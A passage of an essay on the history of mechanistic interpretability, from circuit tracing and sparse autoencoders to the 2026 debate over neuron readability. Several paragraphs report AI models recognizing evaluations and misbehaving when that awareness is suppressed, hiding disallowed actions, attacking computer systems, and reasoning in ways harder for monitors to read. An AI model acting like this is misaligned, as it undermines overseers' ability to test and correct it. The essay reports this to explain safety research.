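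Other groups soon tried the method. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small that matched the model's token predictions 59% of the time. Goodfire tested it on a task that Michael Hanna and colleagues had analyzed in 2023 using ordinary neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Goodfire found features that promoted larger numbers, as expected. But unlike the neurons in the earlier study, some of these features promoted much the same numbers whatever the starting year. A feature could promote 62 even when the war had started in 1790. The replication supports the claim that the method finds relevant features, but raises doubts about whether they divide up the computation as the model does.

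Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making such graphs from open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then worked together on replications and extensions. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) took the approach beyond language by applying it to models of biological cells.

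### The same circuit in ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, challenged the need for learned features. It revisited the agreement task and argued that the earlier comparison had used the wrong units. An MLP layer first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output vector, and previous researchers had counted the coordinates of that vector as neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost completely.

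The team then repeated the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that represented steps such as going from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. Their method needs no transcoder, so it has no error terms for what a transcoder misses.

This conflicts to some extent with *Circuit Tracing*, which reports that cross-layer transcoders did substantially better than neurons on every measure. But Arora, Wu and colleagues mainly asked how few units could reproduce a behavior, while Ameisen and colleagues also measured how interpretable the units were and how much of a graph they explained. A circuit of only 200 neurons may still be hard to interpret if each neuron also responds to unrelated things. Another approach is to change the model rather than the analysis, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable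 circuits* (2025).

### What attribution graphs required

Judged by its technical content, this step depended on earlier work more than any other in the series. Most nodes in an attribution graph are learned features, and the formula for each edge contains their weights. The training method came from sparse autoencoders. The practice of freezing attention patterns came from the 2021 framework, which, according to Ameisen and colleagues, had already outlined essentially the same treatment of MLP layers that they used. Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that in 2021 "we had no way to extract features from superposition", so the team had described attention heads through the properties of matrices instead.

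Attribution graphs did not depend on every result from 2023 and 2024, though. They use none of the autoencoders trained for the earlier papers, because the transcoder learns its own features. The method did not require the dictionary of 34 million features either, since Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits in GPT-2 Small only a month after that dictionary was published. The dictionary mattered mainly as evidence that a large investment in a commercial model would be worthwhile.

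It is less clear whether the field could have taken another route. The circuit for indirect objects shows that researchers could explain a behavior without learned features, but its parts were whole attention heads. The neuron circuits of 2026 come much closer to an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues had said that their later steps would work with neurons and still yield useful insights. Learned features are therefore probably not strictly necessary for tracing some circuits. But Arora, Wu and colleagues already knew which circuit to look for, and they borrowed the idea of a replacement model from earlier work that included *Circuit Tracing*. Their result shows that a shorter route exists, but it doesn't show that anyone would have found it in 2021. If the result holds for a wide range of behaviors, the belief that neurons were unreadable may have slowed the field.

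The external inputs were also larger than for previous steps. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a processor launched in 2022. A well-funded team could easily afford that, but a team in 2020 would have had neither the processor nor a comparable model. The most interesting examples also required a model that could reason in several steps or plan a rhyme.

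Millions of features also need labels, which people cannot write one by one. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2, and tested the labels by prediction, much as Cunningham and colleagues later did for features. Templeton and colleagues used Claude in a similar way, and found that the labels made it much easier to search for features of interest. The researchers who built attribution graphs sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found human labels more reliable. In arithmetic, though, where they could check a feature against every possible sum of two-digit numbers, they found they had mislabeled several. One feature they had labeled as representing sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

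## 2023 to 2026: what more people and money produced

When Anthropic published its dictionary of 4,096 features in October 2023, it said the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". If so, more people and computing power should have sped up the rest of the project. The field gained both over the next three years, so the period is a rough test of how far money can speed up this kind of research. The test is rough because the models also changed a great deal and nobody can rerun those years with a smaller field.

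### How much the field grew

There is no reliable count of researchers in the field. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, the podcaster Robert Wiblin wrote that the field had grown from "a handful of researchers" to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on one branch, which applies simple interpretability tools to safety problems. The names listed for this branch include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, so its boundaries are loose.

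Author lists are easier to check but hardly a better measure. *Zoom In* had six authors in 2020, and the paper by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 27 in March 2025. One of the 27, Hoagy Cunningham, had been first author of the other group's autoencoder paper in 2023, so some of Anthropic's growth came from hiring people already in the field. The work had also spread, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had authors from at least 12 organizations, including AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

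Information about money is even less complete, since the large AI companies don't publish budgets for their interpretability teams. Goodfire, the interpretability company that replicated circuit tracing, announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025. In late 2026 it was in talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Together, these figures suggest that the field grew at least tenfold between 2020 and 2025, but they don't support a more exact estimate.

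### Three repairs for one fault

Much of the new labor in 2024 went into the sparse autoencoder itself. This work was easy to divide because anyone with a few graphics processors could change the design, train the new version, and compare it with everyone else's on how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations and how many features it used per token.

Researchers first tried to stop the sparsity penalty from shrinking feature activations. In April 2024 a group at Google DeepMind published the gated autoencoder, which decides whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, so that the penalty affects only the first decision. In June Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest feature activations on each token and sets the others to zero. They trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. In July the DeepMind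 researchers published JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero if it falls below that feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Suppose there are four features, and the encoder produces these values on two tokens:

| | Encoder's values | TopK, with k = 2 | JumpReLU, with thresholds of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 3, 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Second token | 3, 2, 1, 0.2 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

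Neither TopK nor JumpReLU shrinks the values it keeps. TopK always uses two features here, even when a third is fairly strong, while JumpReLU can use more on a complicated token.

The field therefore had three fixes for the same problem within about three months. Two of them, TopK and JumpReLU, then turned out to produce some features that are active on a large share of tokens and often make no sense. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (SAEs are sparse autoencoders), explained why this happens with JumpReLU. Its training penalty counts active features, so it depends only on their average frequency. One feature that is active on 20% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 20 features that are each active on 1%.

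They fixed this by adding a squared term. If p is the share of tokens on which a feature is active, its cost becomes proportional to

p + p²/p₀

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the second term starts to dominate. With p₀ at 10%, the feature that is active on 20% of tokens costs 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, while the 20 rarer ones cost only 0.22 between them. The change removed most of the very frequent features and made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate.

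Smith and colleagues also found a weakness in the usual practice of scoring a dictionary by the average interpretability of its features. A dictionary could get an excellent average by containing thousands of features for particular pairs of words, even if a few incomprehensible features did nearly all the reconstruction. They recommended giving more weight to features that activate more often.

Another fault, feature absorption, was harder to see. Suppose one feature stands for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training favors using fewer features, so the "short" feature takes over the information about the first letter and the general feature stays off. Anyone using the general feature to find words beginning with S would miss "short" without knowing it. Matryoshka autoencoders address this by training small dictionaries inside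 larger ones. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations without the specific features, so its general features must be active on every relevant word. Smith and colleagues thought this had made substantial progress on absorption.

As trained autoencoders were released openly, fewer researchers had to train their own. In July 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. SAEBench, released in the following months, compared autoencoder designs on eight tests, including whether an autoencoder separates related concepts and whether it can help remove knowledge from a model. Better scores on the two usual measures, sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, did not reliably mean better results on the practical tests.

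Anthropic's forecast holds up well on size. In seven months, the number of features rose from 4,096 in a one-layer model to 34 million in a commercial one. DeepMind's researchers also found that their methods still worked on large models. By this measure, more money and staff produced progress quickly.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If features are the real units of a model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this on a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, and only about 30% appeared in both.

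There are at least two possible explanations. A layer may represent far more features than a dictionary can hold, so that each run finds a different selection. If so, larger dictionaries should eventually contain the same features. Or there may be many equally good ways to divide up the activations, in which case more computing power won't produce a single answer. Anthropic's researchers had already suspected the second explanation in 2023, when they saw features split as their dictionaries grew.

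Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data, where the true features are known, and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. In Conjecture's 2022 experiments, also on artificial data, autoencoders had recovered the original directions over a fairly wide range of settings. Success on artificial data evidently depends a lot on how the data are made, and nobody knows which method comes closest to a real model.

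### A test with harmful prompts

Because a dictionary can be useful even if it is incomplete and somewhat arbitrary, Smith and colleagues looked for a practical task on which autoencoders might beat simpler methods. They chose detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful.

The simpler method was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total means the prompt is probably harmful. The alternative was a sparse probe, which does the same with only a few features from an autoencoder. A linear probe can use thousands of numbers, so it might fit accidental patterns in its training examples. The team expected a sparse probe to rely on the few concepts that matter and therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

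They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 of the same kind and 3,850 from other sources. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusal, to some harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The prompts from other sources used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters. The probes read the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

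The team measured how often a probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both familiar sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar one. A probe with a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

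Part of the reason seems to be that the autoencoder discarded information about harmful intent that the model contained. In another comparison, the team trained linear probes on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, from almost perfect to about 0.95. The concept may also be too complicated to express with a few features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have performed worse.

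The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the dataset. One of the features that best separated the two groups was for question marks, which led the researchers to realize that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws about as well with simpler methods. They also wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) that promising results for autoencoders had repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

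There were exceptions, such as Anthropic researchers' finding that autoencoder features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. Smith and colleagues did not think their own result justified a change of plan, but other groups had reported similar failures at steering models and removing knowledge from them. In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it would give less priority to autoencoder research, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

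This was 17 months after Anthropic's forecast, and serial dependence doesn't explain the delay. Linear probes were old, collections of harmful prompts were available by 2023, and the test didn't require the new autoencoder designs. A team could probably have run something similar in early 2024. Dozens of researchers were instead improving metrics that nobody had shown to be connected to anything useful.

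### DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda and seven colleagues went further in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025. They wrote that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now chose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI, and measured progress on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. One example is to train a model to have a hidden goal and ask researchers who don't know the goal to find it.

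Researchers at Google DeepMind had been disappointed by the progress towards fully reverse engineering models. Autoencoders still made sizable errors, and these were not just noise, because larger dictionaries kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers removed one component of a model, others often compensated, which hid the component's effect. Existing methods also worked poorly on current models' long reasoning, tool use and multi-step actions. Google DeepMind did not rule out that full reverse engineering would work with more time and investment, but considered it one bet among several.

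The team said it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable. Nobody knew how small an autoencoder's error had to be, or what reducing it would make possible. These were scientific questions rather than engineering ones, and Anthropic's forecast failed on them. The extra labor solved problems that researchers had already defined, but it did not quickly reveal that these were the wrong problems.

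Their favorite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Using only the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, Jack Lindsey's team found a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoder features did no better, despite the effort that had gone into them.

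Lindsey's team had five people. DeepMind attributed part of the team's success to good judgment, and part to being among the first to look inside new models and having access to private training data. In this case, a larger group without the right model could not have achieved as much.

The DeepMind team changed direction partly because they thought AGI might arrive within two to five years, and they wanted to do work that would be useful by then. But they said they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they thought research progresses faster with regular tests. DeepMind did not abandon the old tools, and announced a second version of Gemma Scope later the same month.

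### Anthropic's change of direction

A year later, Anthropic made a similar change. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at more than one level of detail.

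Lindsey first explains why such work was in demand. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model had represented internally when it acted, and interpretability researchers were well placed to find out.

Another concern was that safety teams might lose their easiest source of information, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, monitors will need to read activations directly.

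DeepMind gives more weight to the failures of the old program, while Lindsey opens with reasons that have more to do with new needs. In both cases, more capable models changed what was worth studying. Evaluation awareness, for example, was barely observable before 2025, so researchers could not have developed a treatment for it on 2021 models.

### Where the new tools came from

The methods these teams now use most, probing and steering, depend little on the five steps. Language researchers were training probes years before the transformer circuits work. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations or subtracts one. It assumes that concepts correspond to directions, an idea already familiar from word vectors. Neither method requires a theory of superposition or a dictionary.

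In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced Anthropic's most prominent new tool of that year, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts form a small, privileged set that the model can report and reason with, while most of its processing is automatic.

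A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much the model's later output changes when each number in a middle layer changes slightly. The rates vary by context, so the method averages them over many positions. If an activation raises a word's score at a rate of 2 in one context and 4 in another, the lens uses 3. This produces one fixed table for each layer, and a researcher multiplies the layer's activations by that table to get a list of words.

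The average is sensitive to noise. For example, a third context with a spurious rate of 60 would raise it from 3 to 22. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version called the J++ lens, which sorts activations into groups, fits a separate table to each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

Calculating these tables doesn't require an autoencoder or transcoder. The closest predecessor of the J-lens is probably the technique that nostalgebraist published in 2020, which also turned the middle layers of a language model into lists of words. The people are a stronger link to earlier work, since Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Lindsey had all worked on attribution graphs, and their experience with the insides of large models presumably helped.

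Natural language autoencoders are more closely related to the 2023 work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) kept the idea of passing activations through a bottleneck and reconstructing them, but used ordinary text as the bottleneck. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognized that it was being tested but did not say so. The method needs language models good enough to write the descriptions, so no amount of money could have produced it in 2020.

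The training does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on, and checked their main findings by other methods. In a personal blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that such a system can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

Dictionaries also remain in use. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help to predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behavior. Researchers in its fellowship program were still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June 2026. DeepMind considers dictionaries good for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as the planned rhymes that an attribution graph revealed in Claude's poems, but thinks a probe is usually better once researchers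 know what they want to find.

### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao, who had led the work on TopK autoencoders, replied to DeepMind four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thought full reverse engineering was still a viable goal. He argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what has gone wrong, and that researchers were finding circuits that were simpler and more faithful to the model. His evidence included his own team's work on transformers trained so that most of their weights were zero. DeepMind had already addressed this kind of evidence, saying there was no sign that such models would become efficient enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

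One reader asked Gao what full understanding would mean. AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail that no human could hold it all in mind. This is a serious objection to the most literal version of the goal, but not to searching for general principles or the causes of particular failures. Anthropic's researchers had already run into this problem in 2021, with a one-layer model whose algorithm they understood completely.

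A different defense came from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and feared that asking researchers to do so would steer them away from important discoveries. DeepMind's researchers agreed that some people in the field should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. Another commenter, a longtime skeptic, said the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's deference to Olah.

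The record since 2023 partly supports both sides. Researchers with no application in mind discovered that a language model plans ahead when writing poems, and a simple comparison with linear probes exposed a weakness that a year of work on better autoencoders had not. The dispute also depends on how readable neural networks are. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that their ordinary neurons are far easier to understand than researchers had believed, which would make full reverse engineering more promising than either company now assumes.

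## 2026: the claim that superposition was a misdiagnosis

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that gave the field its first examples of superposition. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he argued that he and his colleagues had misread those examples. He now thinks that networks rarely combine unrelated features in the same neuron to save space, so researchers can study neurons directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder to separate the features. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, much of the work since 2022 addressed a problem that rarely occurs in networks.

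### The first examples, reread

The best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. Olah's team had relied on feature visualization to rule out a property shared by cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape.

According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, Cammarata blames the older tool, the program that produces the pictures, for taking shortcuts. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add fur and whiskers that weren't needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made the program stay close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation most. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat raised it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

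The flames and the spray are good evidence for a V detector, because a neuron that only stored cats and cars side by side would not be expected to respond to them. But "V" is a loose category, and cat legs, which were also on the 2020 list, fit it less obviously. The curve detectors passed a stricter test by responding to plain drawings of curves, and a V detector should likewise respond to plain drawings of Vs.

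The other example is the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and took it to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. For that to be true, some later neuron would have to respond to the particular combination of dog neurons that stands for a car, and Cammarata says none does. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published case.

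His team used AI agents to trace this circuit and cut its connections, Leiphone reports. The "dog" neurons turned out to detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides. Feature visualization had shown dogs because dogs far outnumber cars in the training photographs. A car can face the camera too, so the car detector feeds these neurons. They then pass the information to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

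Even if both rereadings are correct, they rule out only the original examples. The toy model did not depend on either example, and the 2023 probing study found its evidence for superposition in language models.

### How a neuron branches

Cammarata still has to explain why so many neurons respond to things that look unrelated. His answer is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

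Superposition would make such combinations more or less arbitrary, since the network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning grows out of an existing one. Researchers can check this by saving a network many times during training and watching how a neuron changes. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them spread to neighboring meanings. The order of the steps is important evidence because people can invent a chain of associations between almost any two things.

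He also retrained the network with later improvements that help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99 and 100%, with the same number of neurons and the same training photographs. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, this change should not have removed it. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a neuron for each kind.

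Leiphone describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were readable, and one combined curves in about ten orientations that had previously had separate detectors. This result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because features in the toy model share dimensions when they are rare, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. McGrath's exact solution of the model allows common and important features to blend in this way. The versions of different sizes are a better test because they include later layers, which have rarer features.

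### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's figures for language models look like a complete reversal of the results from 2023.

| Study | Model | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | Whether a description written by GPT-4 predicts a neuron's activations | about 1.7% of neurons, by the most generous measure |
| Anthropic, 2023 | a one-layer transformer | How well a person could explain examples from the whole range of activations | median score of 0 out of 14 |
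| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Whether one pole of a neuron has one main job | about 90% of poles |

These studies used different models and measured different things. Qwen3-32B is much larger and newer than GPT-2, so the improvement could come from better tools or from more readable neurons. Running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 would help distinguish between these explanations.

The unit of counting also changed. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two quantities:

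a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are different weighted sums of the same inputs. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive and close to zero when g is large and negative, so g acts as a gate. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.9, and the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3 and u is 2, the activation is only −0.3. The neuron can therefore fire strongly in two directions, which Cammarata calls its poles. A neuron that responds to cats at one pole and tax law at the other would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have a single main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, each pole would have a single main job in only 81% of neurons.

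Another 7% or so of the poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures are preliminary and depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general. His tool also marked some of this neuron's activations as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". Anthropic's 2023 test was harder in one respect, because it included weak activations.

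### Descriptions that predict a neuron

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), defined its tests more precisely. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks, called experts. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its activations, so a description of those extremes covers most of what the neuron does.

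They then traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and sorted the results into "modes", or distinct functions. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far more effect than any other. One neuron mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and they treat the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as a secondary question. Their claim is more modest than Cammarata's, since a neuron with two unrelated but clearly described functions would still support it.

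AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which the team tested in three ways.

- **Detection:** a separate model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- **Simulation:** a model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates in place of the missing neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If removing a neuron raised the error by 0.10, for example, and the best possible simulation could undo 0.08 of that, the description would undo about 0.06.
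- **Synthesis:** a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy, because random text rarely mentions Colorado. Simulation is closer to what OpenAI measured in 2023, although it covers only strong activations. Synthesis is the most impressive, because a description that only fitted a few examples probably wouldn't produce a new record.

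Neurons can be readable without being the right units. Szegedy's team had found in 2013 that random combinations of a vision model's neurons seemed as meaningful as single neurons, so Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines. If random directions had equally few modes, neurons would not be special. But the headline figures for detection, simulation and synthesis show only that neurons can be described well. They don't compare neurons with random directions, so they don't show that neurons are better units than the alternatives.

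The field's history gives good reason to insist on such comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An AI agent that writes fluent descriptions could make this problem worse, though testing the descriptions on new text partly guards against it.

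Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program reached a similar view of neurons by a different method. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the token "John", because the program is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

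*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Autoencoder features had also done worse than linear probes on this kind of task, so a unit that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily a good detector.

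### The critics

Cammarata's essay drew far more attention than interpretability research usually does. Sam Altman praised it, according to *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026). Altman had taken a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information, so the company has a commercial stake in the claim.

Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports the views of three. The Stanford linguist Chris Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. He felt that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture.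 Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton and Cammarata are probably measuring different things, which would explain why Hilton's figure seems hard to reconcile with Cammarata's 90%. Hilton's center looks for explanations that help predict a network's behavior. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), which Hilton co-authored, aims to learn more about a network's outputs than running it on random inputs would reveal. Labeling every neuron would not achieve this by itself.

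In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are therefore cleaner by Goodfire's measure, but a full account of a single prediction involves many more neurons. An account of one narrow behavior can involve far fewer, as Arora and colleagues showed with their circuits of about 200 neurons.

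The group also found that Goodfire's sparsity figure left out an expert that is active on every token. With this expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group had not yet checked whether this also held for Goodfire's model, and thought it might not.

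Evidence against neurons also comes from AlexNet, an older vision network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that people found AlexNet's main principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, easier to understand than its most important neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has the same faults as the original InceptionV1. There is little public evidence either way for the strongest current models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a blogger who admired Goodfire's work regretted that nobody outside the large companies could say whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

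### Readable neurons in a crowded stream

Readable neurons and superposition could coexist in different parts of the same model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons, because doing so everywhere would create too much interference and the residual stream needs the space far more.

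The arithmetic supports this view of the stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, each of which writes to the stream in a fixed direction. The stream has only 5,376 dimensions, so at most 5,376 of these directions can be mutually perpendicular. If just 1% of the neurons have a distinct meaning, they write about 13,000 features to the stream. That is superposition by the 2022 definition, unless the model erases most of these features before it adds others. Finding more neurons with separate, readable roles would therefore imply a more crowded stream.

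The toy-model paper had a separate experiment for each case. The pentagon experiment stored features in a layer without neurons, which resembles the residual stream, while the absolute-value experiment produced superposition in the neurons. Cammarata's evidence counts mainly against superposition in neurons. People at Goodfire had already been considering similar ideas. On the podcast page for Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP layers as fairly sparse and tractable already, and expects the residual stream and the attention layers to need other tools.

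### How long a detour

If superposition is real in the residual stream but rare in neurons, only part of the work from 2022 to 2025 was a detour. The tools for decomposing MLP layers, namely Anthropic's 2023 autoencoders and the transcoders in attribution graphs, would have been largely unnecessary, although they helped produce some useful findings, such as the discovery of planned rhymes. The dictionaries for the residual stream, including the one with 34 million features, would still have been useful.

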